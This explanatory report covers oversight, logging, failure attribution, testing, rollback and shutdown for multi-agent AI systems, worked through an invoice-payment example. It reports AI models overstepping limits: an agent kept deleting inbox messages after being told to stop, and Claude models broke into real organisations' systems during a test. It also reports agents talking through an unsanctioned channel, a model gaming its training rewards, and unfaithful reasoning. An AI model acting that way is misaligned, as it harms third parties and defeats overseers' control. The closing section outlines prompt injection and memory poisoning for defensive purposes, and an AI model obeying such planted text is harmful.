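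The company can save the clerk's attention for doubtful cases by having software settle the clear ones. Policy as code means writing a rule in a form that a program can check before each action. For the payments agent, the rule in plain language might be:

> Block the transfer if the company has already paid this invoice, if the amount doesn't match an approved purchase order, or if the bank account differs from the one in the supplier file. Hold any other transfer over £10,000 for a clerk. Send the rest.

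The payment software runs these checks, so the agent can't skip them, whereas it can ignore an instruction in its prompt. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. IMDA therefore prefers fixed rules in the surrounding system to instructions in a prompt, especially for riskier actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking authority centrally at every request, since a permission granted at start-up may be out of date by the time the agent uses it.

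Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses such rules for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total transfer. According to IMDA, protected hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them. The agent works with reference codes and never receives salaries or bank details. On its own, however, a ceiling on the total wouldn't catch an overpayment to one employee that an underpayment to another cancelled out.

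The invoice rule has limitations too. If the software looks up the purchase order in the agents' shared memory, a false entry there could allow a bad payment, so the software should read the order from the accounts system. A dishonest employee could also split one £12,400 order into two of £6,200, and neither payment would reach the clerk. The company could add a limit on each supplier's daily total, but only if someone anticipated this kind of fraud.

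Rules that examine one action at a time can't catch harm that builds up over several steps, as with the auditor's file. Hossain and colleagues built software that tracks which data went into each file. When they used it to block actions in tests with one agent, the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Other aims are hard to put into a rule. The company might want to block "suspicious" invoices, but a program can't apply that word without a person or a model to interpret it, and models make mistakes. Yan had a language model label 100 tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete data. Its labels exactly matched those of human reviewers for 69% of the tools, although the set was chosen to include difficult cases. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond what the user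 intended. For example, the payments agent could follow the rule but pay a batch of valid invoices three weeks early, leaving the company short of cash.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight and logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers, which develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their outputs and stop them. The systems must also record events automatically. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and retain any logs they control.

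None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the duties for stand-alone systems would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026, while many of the technical standards were still in development. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally fall under them only if their design later changes significantly. Organisations that often replace the models behind their agents will need to judge whether a replacement is a significant design change.

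Paying invoices isn't one of the listed areas, so the invoice system probably falls outside these duties. If the Act covers the company, the company already has a more general duty to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though it need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if someone uses their systems' output there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

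If the company then builds a recruitment system from three vendors' agents, it may become the provider of the whole system and would need information from all three vendors to meet its duties. The amended Article 25, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a written agreement between the provider and each supplier about the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. If the company turns a vendor's ordinary agent into a high-risk system, the vendor must hand over documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing. A vendor can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

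The requirement for a written agreement doesn't cover tools, other than general-purpose AI models, that third parties publish under a free and open-source licence. Agents often rely on such tools. It is also unclear whether the requirement would cover an outside agent that only exchanges messages with the recruitment system, such as one acting for a job applicant.

Which authority enforces the rules depends partly on who built the system. The European Commission's AI Office has sole authority over most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. Under the European Union's new regulation, the Office can demand access and explanations, order a company to preserve data, and inspect its premises. Providers of high-risk systems under the Office's authority must report serious incidents to it. A system that combines several companies' agents and models will usually come under national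 authorities instead.

The AI Act's fines don't compensate anyone. If the invoice system pays a fraudster, Calder Print will have to rely on its contract with the company. The company can recover the loss from its vendors only as far as its contracts with them and general law allow.

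## Explainability: reconstructing a decision made by several agents

Suppose Calder Print sends a smaller invoice, for £1,240, and the scan is blurred. The intake agent reads the amount as £12,400 and writes that to the shared memory. The records agent finds an old catalogue order for the same amount and adds a note that the invoice is correct. The payments agent drafts a transfer for £12,400, the clerk approves it after only a glance, and the company discovers the mistake a month later.

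Whoever has to explain the payment faces four separate questions:

1. What happened?
2. Which agent's act changed the outcome?
3. Why did the model choose that act?
4. Who was at fault?

A company can answer the first question from good logs, and rerunning the task with one thing changed helps answer the second. The evidence on the third is much weaker. The fourth depends on what each agent and person was supposed to do, which the company has to decide for itself.

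### Logs and provenance graphs

An action log lists what each agent did, in sequence. If it contains only the agents' outputs, it may show that the records agent wrote "in order" but not whether that agent received the wrong amount or compared the right amount with the wrong order. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing inputs matter, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. An LLM agent searching the complete logs identified the responsible agent in 66% of the failures and the exact step in 30%, compared with 54% and 17% when the logs contained only outputs.

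Most of the fields below come from the logs that Chen and colleagues collected. The details about permissions and sources come from *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026), an opinion piece by an engineer at the bank Capital One.

- **Run:** an identifier that links all the steps of one task, the original instruction, and the version of each agent's model, prompt and tool list.
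- **Step:** its number and time, and the identity of the agent. Each agent needs its own identity, because a shared account hides which one acted.
- **Input:** the full text the model received, where each item came from, and when the agent retrieved it.
- **Output:** the model's full response, and anything the agent wrote to shared memory.
- **Tool calls:** the tool's name, the arguments, the result, and whether the call succeeded.
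- **Authority:** the agent's permissions at that moment, the version of the rule that allowed the action, and any human approval.

A log this full will contain personal data, and Goli accepts that an agent that only summarises public documents needs less recording than one that moves money. The log must also cover channels that nobody planned. Goli cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into an evaluation of OpenAI agents. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, none of which would have appeared in a log of official messages alone.

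A provenance graph shows which events depended on which, which a list in time order does not. It has an arrow from each piece of information to whatever used it. In the invoice system, arrows would run from the e-mail to the intake agent's entry, from that entry to the records agent's note, and from both the entry and the note to the draft transfer. The investigator can start at the payment and follow the arrows backwards, ignoring everything else the agents did that morning.

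Some links between steps are easy to record, such as the one from a tool request to its result. Others are implicit in ordinary language. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer when a later step relied on an earlier one, for example when a calculation used a figure from a web page. An inferred link can be wrong, so it is better for a company's software to record the source each time an agent reads an entry.

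Even a correct graph shows only where information went. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), agents looked for the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. The graph would look the same if the program had been wrong and the agent had copied its output faithfully. *BLADE* therefore uses a model to check, at selected handovers, whether the receiving agent used its source properly. Adding these checks to the graph improved identification of the failing step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on four sets of failures. The graph alone gave mixed results and made identification slightly worse on one set.

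### Rerunning the task with one thing changed

To run a counterfactual test on the records agent's note, the company can restore a copy of the system to the moment before the agent wrote the note and substitute a blank one. The copy must not be able to move real money. Because the models' outputs vary, the company needs to run the test repeatedly and compare how often the wrong payment occurs with the original note and with the blank one.

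A rerun shows that an act made a difference, but it may not show where the error began. For example, correcting either the intake agent's entry or the draft transfer might prevent the wrong payment. *SIRCA* (2026) points out that methods that measure only effects on the final outcome have trouble separating the origin of an error from the steps that passed it on. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, reruns raised the share of correctly identified steps only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%.

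Another difficulty is that agents can cause a failure jointly. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition, is a standard way to split the effect between them. Imagine the agents joining the group one at a time, and record how much each one changes the result when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order of joining:

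$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, $S$ is any group without agent $i$, and $v(S)$ is the result that $S$ produces. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before agent $i$.

For the invoice system, let $v(S)$ be the chance of a wrong payment when the agents in $S$ act as they did and a safe default replaces each of the others. The default for the intake agent is the correct amount, typed in by hand. For the records agent it is a blank note, and for the payments agent it is no transfer at all. The clerk approves whatever arrives. Suppose the reruns give these invented results:

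- With the intake and payments agents acting as they did, the chance is 0.6.
- With the records and payments agents, it is 0.3, because the payments agent sometimes copies £12,400 from the note even when the entry is correct.
- With all three, it is 0.9.
- With any other group, it is 0.

| Order of joining | Intake adds | Records adds | Payments adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake, records, payments | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
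| Intake, payments, records | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Records, intake, payments | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Records, payments, intake | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Payments, intake, records | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Payments, records, intake | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.30** | **0.15** | **0.45** |

The shares add up to 0.9, the chance of a wrong payment when all three agents act as they did. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which applies the method to LLM agents, lists this as one of three properties that make the division fair. The other two are that agents with equal effects get equal shares and that an agent with no effect gets zero. A share can also be negative, which here would mean the agent had made the wrong payment less likely.

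The false amount entered the system at intake, but the payments agent has the largest causal share because no money can leave without that agent. Any agent that carries out the final action will tend to have a large share for the same reason, however well it does its job, so a large share is not evidence of fault.

The shares also depend on the defaults. Suppose the records agent's default were a careful check that always caught the false amount, instead of a blank note. The intake and payments agents would then never cause a wrong payment without the records agent's mistake, so 0.6 would become 0. The records agent's share would rise from 0.15 to 0.35, and the intake agent's would fall from 0.30 to 0.20, even though no agent had behaved differently. Anyone who reports a Shapley value should therefore report the defaults too.

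Computation is also a problem, because each added agent doubles the number of groups to test. Three agents form eight groups, counting the empty one, but ten form 1,024. Running each of those 20 times takes 20,480 runs, and an estimate of a true probability of 0.3 would still have a standard error of about 0.1. An investigator can reduce the work by sampling only some of the orders. Another method, leave-one-out, needs fewer runs because it replaces one agent at a time. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that used it to estimate the effect of individual messages. In the invoice example, leave-one-out gives effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, which add up to twice the actual risk because the agents' effects overlap.

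### Deciding who was at fault

Researchers who study failures usually look for a single decisive step, but they define it differently. Deng and colleagues choose the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed, which in the invoice case is the intake agent's misreading. Chen and colleagues consider each component's role. If a later component is supposed to catch an error, they treat the system as recoverable until that component misses it. By this rule, the decisive step is the records agent's failure to compare the amount with the right order.

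Both answers are useful for repairs, since the company could improve how it reads scans or tighten how it matches orders. They are less suitable for assigning blame, because if the company extended the second rule to its staff, it would blame the clerk simply for being the last check.

Experts also disagree about which steps caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists to mark every step that helped cause the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of the disagreement was about how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one specialist might expect them to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

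In and colleagues deliberately gave the specialists no guidance on which view to take. Chen and colleagues, who used a definition based on roles, report better agreement between their annotators before any discussion. Agreement was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two studies measured agreement differently, but a shared standard seems likely to help. A company could set one in advance by writing down which agent or person must check what.

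### Finding the failing step automatically

The specialists needed about 31 minutes for each of the longer runs, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Much of this research uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. The task is to name the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. The runs come from automatically assembled teams of agents, averaging 9 steps, and from a hand-built system, averaging 29.

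The benchmark came with three simple methods for finding the error that caused a failure. A language model can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it finds the error, or repeatedly choose which half contains it. Deng and colleagues tried all three with models from 2026. Reading the whole log at once identified the agent that made the error in about 62% of the failures, but the exact step in only 15% to 18%. Repeated halving found the step more often, in 32% to 38%.

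Newer methods do better. Before choosing among suspicious steps, Deng and colleagues trace how each one affected later steps. Guo and colleagues add the checks at handovers. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on the internal activations of a larger model reading the log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tested how well commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, did from a prompt alone. Where the table gives a range for natural failures, one end is for short runs and the other for long ones.

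| Study | Right agent, natural failures | Right step, natural failures | Right step, inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues (best model) | 72.3% | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 58.6–66.7% | 31.0–54.0% | 56.6–80.9% |
| Jin and colleagues | – | 33.3–45.4% | 91.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues (Opus 5) | 66.7–82.1% | 35.7–50.8% | – |

These scores are well above chance. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, random guessing found the right step in about 16% of the short runs and 6% of the long ones. But the studies used different models and procedures, so small differences between their scores mean little. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report for long runs imply a test set of only 28 runs, so one extra correct answer adds 3.6 points.

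The scores in the last column probably overstate how well the methods would do on real failures. They come from *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failures that researchers made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. The right answer is therefore known, but an artificial error may be easier to spot than a real one. In 636 of 811 runs from one system, Guo and colleagues found that the inserted step could be identified because it was the only one that didn't match the orchestrator's own notes, so they removed the notes before testing. Jin and colleagues' method, which scored 91.4%, had the further advantage of being trained on other failures from the same benchmark.

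The low scores on natural failures come largely from insisting on one right answer, according to In and colleagues. They scored models on how well the models ranked the steps that the specialists had marked, giving more credit for steps that several specialists agreed on. On long runs, the best single model scored 0.44 out of 1, against 0.13 for random guessing. This supports their view that earlier tests understated the models' ability, but 0.44 is still well short of a perfect score. Pooling answers from different developers' models raised the score to about 0.50.

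For the invoice company, a tool like this would be more useful for producing a shortlist of possible steps than for picking one. On one set of 85 failures, the first choice of the method by Jin and colleagues was right 36% of the time, but the right step was among its top five 78% of the time. Such tools can also be cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that theirs cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs they tested. However, all of these methods require someone to know already that a run has failed, and the company took a month to notice its wrong payment.

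### Why the model chose that act

Suppose the investigator has traced the £12,400 to the payments agent's prompt, which contained both the intake agent's entry and the records agent's note. Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input affected a model's output. LIME, a common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, observes how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the pattern. SHAP, another method, uses Shapley values, but with pieces of the input in place of agents. Either might show that the amount in the note influenced the output more than the amount in the entry.

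That would explain one model's response to one prompt, but not how the wrong amount got into the note. Raza and colleagues consider both methods limited in multi-agent systems, where each agent has its own context and information also travels through shared memory. They describe attempts to combine feature attribution with provenance graphs. An investigator would have to repeat the analysis for each agent along the path.

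An explanation in ordinary language is easier to read. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Raza and colleagues suggest that another agent could turn the log into a narrative for users. Such explanations may sound convincing but leave out what determined the decision.

*Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether language models' text acknowledged hints added to their questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers. Two other models mentioned them in 97.8% of their traces but in only 3.0% and 5.3% of their answers. A company that keeps only the final messages could therefore lose most of the evidence about what influenced its agents.

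Keeping the reasoning traces helps, but they aren't fully reliable either. Across all the models, one automated classifier rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, and a second rated 82.6% as faithful. Their results differed most on hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Because the two figures are 13 points apart, neither should be treated as precise. The researchers also had an advantage over the invoice company, because they knew which hint to look for.

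A model's text can also omit information that its internal activations contain. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the failing step from small models' activations while the models read a log. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the best prompt identified the right step in 14% of the short runs, and the probe did so in 48%. They conclude that the models contain knowledge they don't express. But the probes were trained on labelled failures and the prompted models were not, so some of the gap may come from the extra training. The method needs access to a model's activations, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

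Software outside the model can still record what the agents did. Chen and colleagues captured every request, response and tool interaction by placing a program between the agents and their language models, without changing the agents. Goli recommends that a separate policy layer decide whether to allow an action and record the decision, so that the record doesn't rely on the model's reasoning. In the invoice system, the shared memory can log each read and write, and the payment software can log each draft and approval. If the payments agent then gives a false explanation, the log will still show what it read and what it tried to pay.

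The company can also test the explanation. Suppose the payments agent's stated reasoning is that it took the amount from the intake agent's entry. The investigator can correct the entry to £1,240, leave the records agent's note unchanged, and rerun the last steps 20 times. If the payments agent still drafts £12,400 in six of the reruns, its explanation left out the note's influence.

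## Model operations: changing, testing and stopping a system of agents

An investigator can rerun the £12,400 payment only if the company can rebuild its system as it was that morning. The company needs the same ability to compare a proposed change with the current system, and to go back if the change turns out badly. This work belongs to the ModelOps pillar, and it is harder with several agents because a change to one can affect the others and some of their actions can't be undone.

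### What a version has to include

Engineers call the software around a model the harness. The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (UNU, 2026) defines it as the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects the outside world. A July update from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) also includes planning, checking outputs and coordination between agents.

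ASD concludes from recent cyber security benchmarks that a well-built harness can affect capability as much as the model inside it. Mid-tier models in a good harness can do about as well as the best models. ASD was writing about tools that find security flaws, and consulted several companies that make them, so the finding may not fully apply to paying invoices. If it applies even partly, the model's name alone does not describe the system well.

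A version of the invoice system therefore needs to cover six things:

| Part | What to record | A change that is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The exact model each agent uses, and its settings | The developer updates a model but keeps its name |
| Prompts | The full standing instructions of every agent | Someone rewords one sentence for the orchestrator |
| Tools | The tool's code and the description the model reads | A new description leads an agent to choose a different tool |
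| Permissions | What each agent may read, write and spend | The records agent gains the right to edit supplier files |
| Memory | Its structure, its deletion rules and dated copies of its contents | Old entries stay in place after their format changes |
| Connections | Which agent sends what to which, and in what form | The intake agent starts sending the invoice date instead of the due date |

Tool descriptions need a version number even when the tool's code stays the same. Anthropic had an agent test a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrite the tool's description. Agents that used the new description finished tasks in 40% less time.

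The company can give one release number to a fixed set of models, prompts, tools, permissions and connections. The memory changes with every invoice, so the company also needs to copy it regularly and label each copy with the release that was running.

### How a change to one agent can break another

Suppose the company gives the intake agent a newer model, which reads scans better and passes every test of that agent. The intake agent now also adds the remark "amount confirmed" to some entries after rereading the attachment. The records agent has not changed, but it treats the remark as evidence that someone has already compared the amount with the purchase order, so it skips the comparison on some invoices. Tests of the records agent on old entries would miss this because those entries don't contain the remark.

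The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that subtle incompatibilities between closely linked components can cause the whole system to fail. They recommend testing agents with different tools and models, and with and without other agents present.

Testing every combination of agent versions is impractical. If the company adds a fifth agent to answer suppliers' questions, and each agent has three possible versions, there are $3^5 = 243$ combinations. Running 200 old invoices through each would take 48,600 runs. Eleven well-chosen combinations would include every pairing of versions for any two agents, but they could miss a fault that appears only when three particular versions run together. Preventing most of the combinations from running takes less testing. The company tests one set of versions as a release, keeps the previous release as a fallback, and doesn't let anyone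 update a single agent on its own.

### Reliability over many steps

A system can be unreliable even if each of its steps rarely fails. If a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, and all must succeed, the chance of success is $p^n$. A 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and 36% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time. For 99% of these tasks to succeed, each step would need to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

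This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Both assumptions can make the result too pessimistic. If all the errors fell on the same 5% of invoices, perhaps those with illegible scans, 95% of tasks would succeed instead of 36%. The result can also be too optimistic if the 95% used in the calculation comes from tests on cleaner invoices than suppliers send.

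Checks relax the second assumption. Suppose a check catches a share $c$ of bad outputs but also rejects a share $f$ of good ones, and the agent gets one more try after a rejection. The step's chance of success becomes

$$p' = p\,[1 + (1-p)(c-f)]$$

A check that rejects good and bad work equally often therefore achieves nothing. The table assumes a check that catches 90% of errors and never rejects good work.

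| Success rate per step | No check | One check at the end, then a full rerun | A check after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 95% | 98% |
| 95% | 36% | 57% | 86% |

Checking each step works better because a full rerun has to get all 20 steps right again. If the check also rejected 10% of good work, the 86% would fall to 79%. A check that uses the same model as the agent may miss the errors the agent is most likely to make, which would lower $c$.

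Anthropic's research system saves checkpoints, so after a fault it can resume where an agent left off. The invoice system can do the same until the payments agent sends the money. After that, retrying could pay the supplier twice, so the most valuable check is the one just before the transfer.

### Inventory and tests

Work on a release starts with the company's register of agents, which should also list each agent's current version. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents running.

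Tests of each agent can start small. Anthropic began with about 20 typical queries, because early changes to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, and 20 queries are enough to show a difference that large. Approving a system that sends money requires a larger test. If an agent handles 20 test invoices without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above 1% at that level takes about 300 consecutive error-free invoices.

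Tests of the whole system have to allow for agents reaching the right result in different ways. Anthropic therefore checks the final state instead of requiring a fixed sequence of steps, and divides complex work into checkpoints. For an invoice, the final state is right if the company has paid the right supplier the right amount once. The company still needs a checkpoint to confirm that the records agent compared the invoice with the purchase order, because a correct invoice would reach the right final state even if the agent skipped that step. People should also test the system. Anthropic's human testers noticed that its early agents preferred web pages designed to rank highly in search results over more authoritative sources.

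Some dangerous interactions are easier to find on paper. The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which analysts use to look for harm that can arise even when every component works as designed. For each instruction that one component gives another, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, late or cut short. In the invoice system, they might notice that someone could cancel an order after the records agent has approved the invoice but before the payments agent pays it.

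### When a test reaches the real world

A test can do damage if the test environment is less isolated than its operators think. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environments. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In one test, a model published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the host site removed it.

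Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Each run involved a single agent, so the incidents are not evidence of how groups of agents fail, but groups need test environments too. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a person to intervene if an alarm had gone off.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It changed its view in September, based partly on rerunning sections of the tests with altered evidence. Anthropic now believes the models were reckless and tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. It admits that it had relied too much on the models' own statements about what they believed. It still thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. METR is due to investigate independently, which matters because Anthropic is judging its own models.

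Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks its testing partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution, since agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", rather than as claims that may be false. In Anthropic's own tests, a new monitor can block an action, end the task and alert a person.

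ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It puts the controls in a testing harness, meaning the tools, monitoring and procedures that constrain and observe an agent during a test. The guidance is for tests of cyber security abilities and doesn't cover systems in ordinary use.

The invoice company can apply the same principle to its test copy. Before each run, a program inside the copy should try to contact the real bank and mail server, and the test should go ahead only if both attempts fail. The copy should also contain every purchase order that the test invoices need, so that the records agent does not need to search elsewhere.

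### Limited release

Ordinary software can often be updated when nobody is using it, but Anthropic's research agents run almost continuously, so some are always in the middle of a task. Anthropic therefore uses "rainbow deployments", running the old and new versions side by side while gradually moving work to the new one. For the invoice company, this would mean that an invoice started under release 14 also finishes under the same release.

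The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents more access and independence in stages, and withdrawing them after failures. The company could first run release 15 on copies of real invoices, with no ability to make payments. It could then let the release handle small invoices from long-standing suppliers, with a clerk approving each payment.

A limited release can still affect every invoice if the old and new agents share memory. A wrong supplier record from release 15 could reach the payments agent in release 14. The trial therefore needs its own memory, or at least labels on its entries so that the older agents ignore them.

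Reviewers also have to keep up with the changes. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its model training environments for about a month because staff were creating environments faster than the company could vet them. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms. A company where every department edits its own agents' prompts could develop a similar backlog.

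### Monitoring, and the time it takes to notice

Time to detect is the time from when a fault first takes effect until someone recognises it. Time to recover is the time from that recognition until the system is working safely again. Some organisations measure recovery time from the start of the fault, so a company that reports the figure should define it.

Suppose a fault in the invoice system spoils 1% of 500 payments a day. If the company notices after 20 working days and takes one more day to recover, it makes 105 bad payments, 100 of them before it notices the fault. Recovering twice as fast would prevent only two or three of them.

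Anthropic reported three incidents in July, the earliest of which dated from April. It found them on 24 July, roughly three months after the earliest, in a search that took a day. Anthropic was searching because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic stopped all its cyber security evaluations on 23 July and had resumed them, with new safeguards, by 31 August.

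The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The first search had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of records. An average time to detect includes only the faults that someone has found, so it tends to be too low.

Good tracing helps engineers find the cause of a failure faster. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents were missing obvious information, the engineers at first couldn't tell whether the agents had searched badly, chosen poor sources or used a broken tool. Full records of each run let them identify the cause. Anthropic also monitors patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions without reading individual conversations, which protects users' privacy.

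A change in how often the records agent queries invoices could reveal the fault with the "amount confirmed" remark. If the agent normally queries 4% of invoices and the share drops to 0.5% after a release, someone should investigate, even if no supplier has complained. The agencies recommend using several independent monitors and comparing what agents report with the system's logs.

### Why rollback is harder than in ordinary software

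Rollback means returning to an earlier version, which often solves the problem with ordinary software. The invoice company can reinstall release 14, but that won't bring back money release 15 sent or e-mails suppliers have read. It can ask a bank to try to recover a payment, or send a correction, but these are new actions that may fail.

Rolling back the agents doesn't undo changes to their shared memory. If a fraudster has put a false bank account there, the older agents will read it too. Restoring Sunday's copy of the memory would remove the false account, but also the record of every invoice paid since Sunday, so the agents might pay those invoices again. The payment software's check for duplicate payments should therefore use the accounts system, which the rollback doesn't change. If every memory entry includes its source, the company can instead delete only the false account and whatever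 the agents derived from it.

The company also has to fix whatever caused the fault. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on one of its models by going back to a copy from before the model had learned to game its rewards. It also changed the training environments so that the model wouldn't learn this behaviour again. Similarly, if the false bank account came in through a supplier's e-mail, the next such e-mail could put it back.

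Finally, a company that rents a model can't go back to an older one after the developer withdraws it. Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* reports that Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reviewed selected large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025 and found that some relied heavily on one AI provider without adequate plans for losing it. A substitute from another developer would create a new combination of agents, so the company needs to test that combination before an emergency.

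### Stopping a system in the middle of its work

Shutting down the orchestrator may not stop the system. Agents it has already started can continue their tasks and keep their permissions, and some may have created subagents that no operator has noticed. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple query.

A stop control for the invoice system needs to do the following:

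1. **Cut off the tools.** The payment and mail software refuses all requests from the agents. This protects the money even if some agents are still running.
2. **Block new work.** Incoming e-mails wait in a queue, and no agent can create another.
3. **End every task.** Each subagent has an identifier that links it to the original task, so the control can find all of them. The tools refuse any agent that isn't on the register.
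4. **Settle unfinished actions.** A person compares the agents' records with the bank's.
5. **Keep the evidence.** The control saves the logs and the memory before anyone repairs them.
6. **Wait for a person.** No agent can restart the system.

The fourth step matters because stopping can cause errors. The payments agent might send £12,400 and be stopped before it records the bank's confirmation. After a restart, it would find no confirmation and might pay again. A unique reference for each transfer would let the payment software reject the duplicate.

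Not every fault justifies a complete stop. If the only problem is a slow supplier database, the company can stop accepting new invoices and finish processing the current ones. If money is going to the wrong account, it should cut off the payment tool immediately.

Agents also need a way to give up on a task. In the January incident, Anthropic's model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its test. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. The records agent should therefore be able to return an invoice as "unable to match" without trying every other tool.

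ASD's November guidance advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown and to use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. A useful drill would use the test copy, with several invoices in progress and some subagents running, and measure how long the last subagent takes to stop. If the credentials expire after 15 minutes and nothing renews them, even an agent that the stop control missed will lose its access within that time.

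Retirement is a planned, permanent stop. Before the company retires the records agent, it has to find every other agent that reads the records agent's notes, because the payments agent might treat a missing note as approval. The company then revokes the records agent's credentials, removes anything that could restart it, and decides which logs and memory entries to keep. If the company deleted only the agent's program, the agent's password to the supplier files could still work, with nobody monitoring its use.

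## Malicious instructions that pass from agent to agent

A fraudster can put a false bank account into the invoice system's shared memory without breaking into the company's computers. The fraudster may only need to send an e-mail containing instructions that an agent wrongly follows, an attack called prompt injection.

### Why agents follow text they should only read

Most business software keeps instructions apart from data. Payment software, for example, has a field for the supplier's name and treats anything in that field as a name. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the company's instructions and the supplier's e-mail as one sequence of text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a blog post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this as the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system doesn't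 clearly separate its own instructions from outside data.

Labels like the ones in Codex's prompts, and training that gives outside text less authority, make a model less likely to obey the e-mail. But an agent can't ignore every request it reads. If Calder Print asks the company to quote a reference number with its payment, the payments agent should include it. A request to use a different bank account may look just as ordinary. The two requests differ in whether the sender has the authority to make them, which the wording can't prove.

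Malicious text can reach an agent in four ways:

- Direct injection: the attacker types the text into the system, for example through a chat window for suppliers.
- Indirect injection: the attacker puts the text in something an agent will read during its work, such as an e-mail, a web page or the result of a tool call.
- Injection between agents: an agent that has read the text passes it on in a message, and the next agent follows it.
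- Memory poisoning: an agent stores the text, or a false statement based on it, and an agent retrieves and trusts it later, perhaps in a different task.

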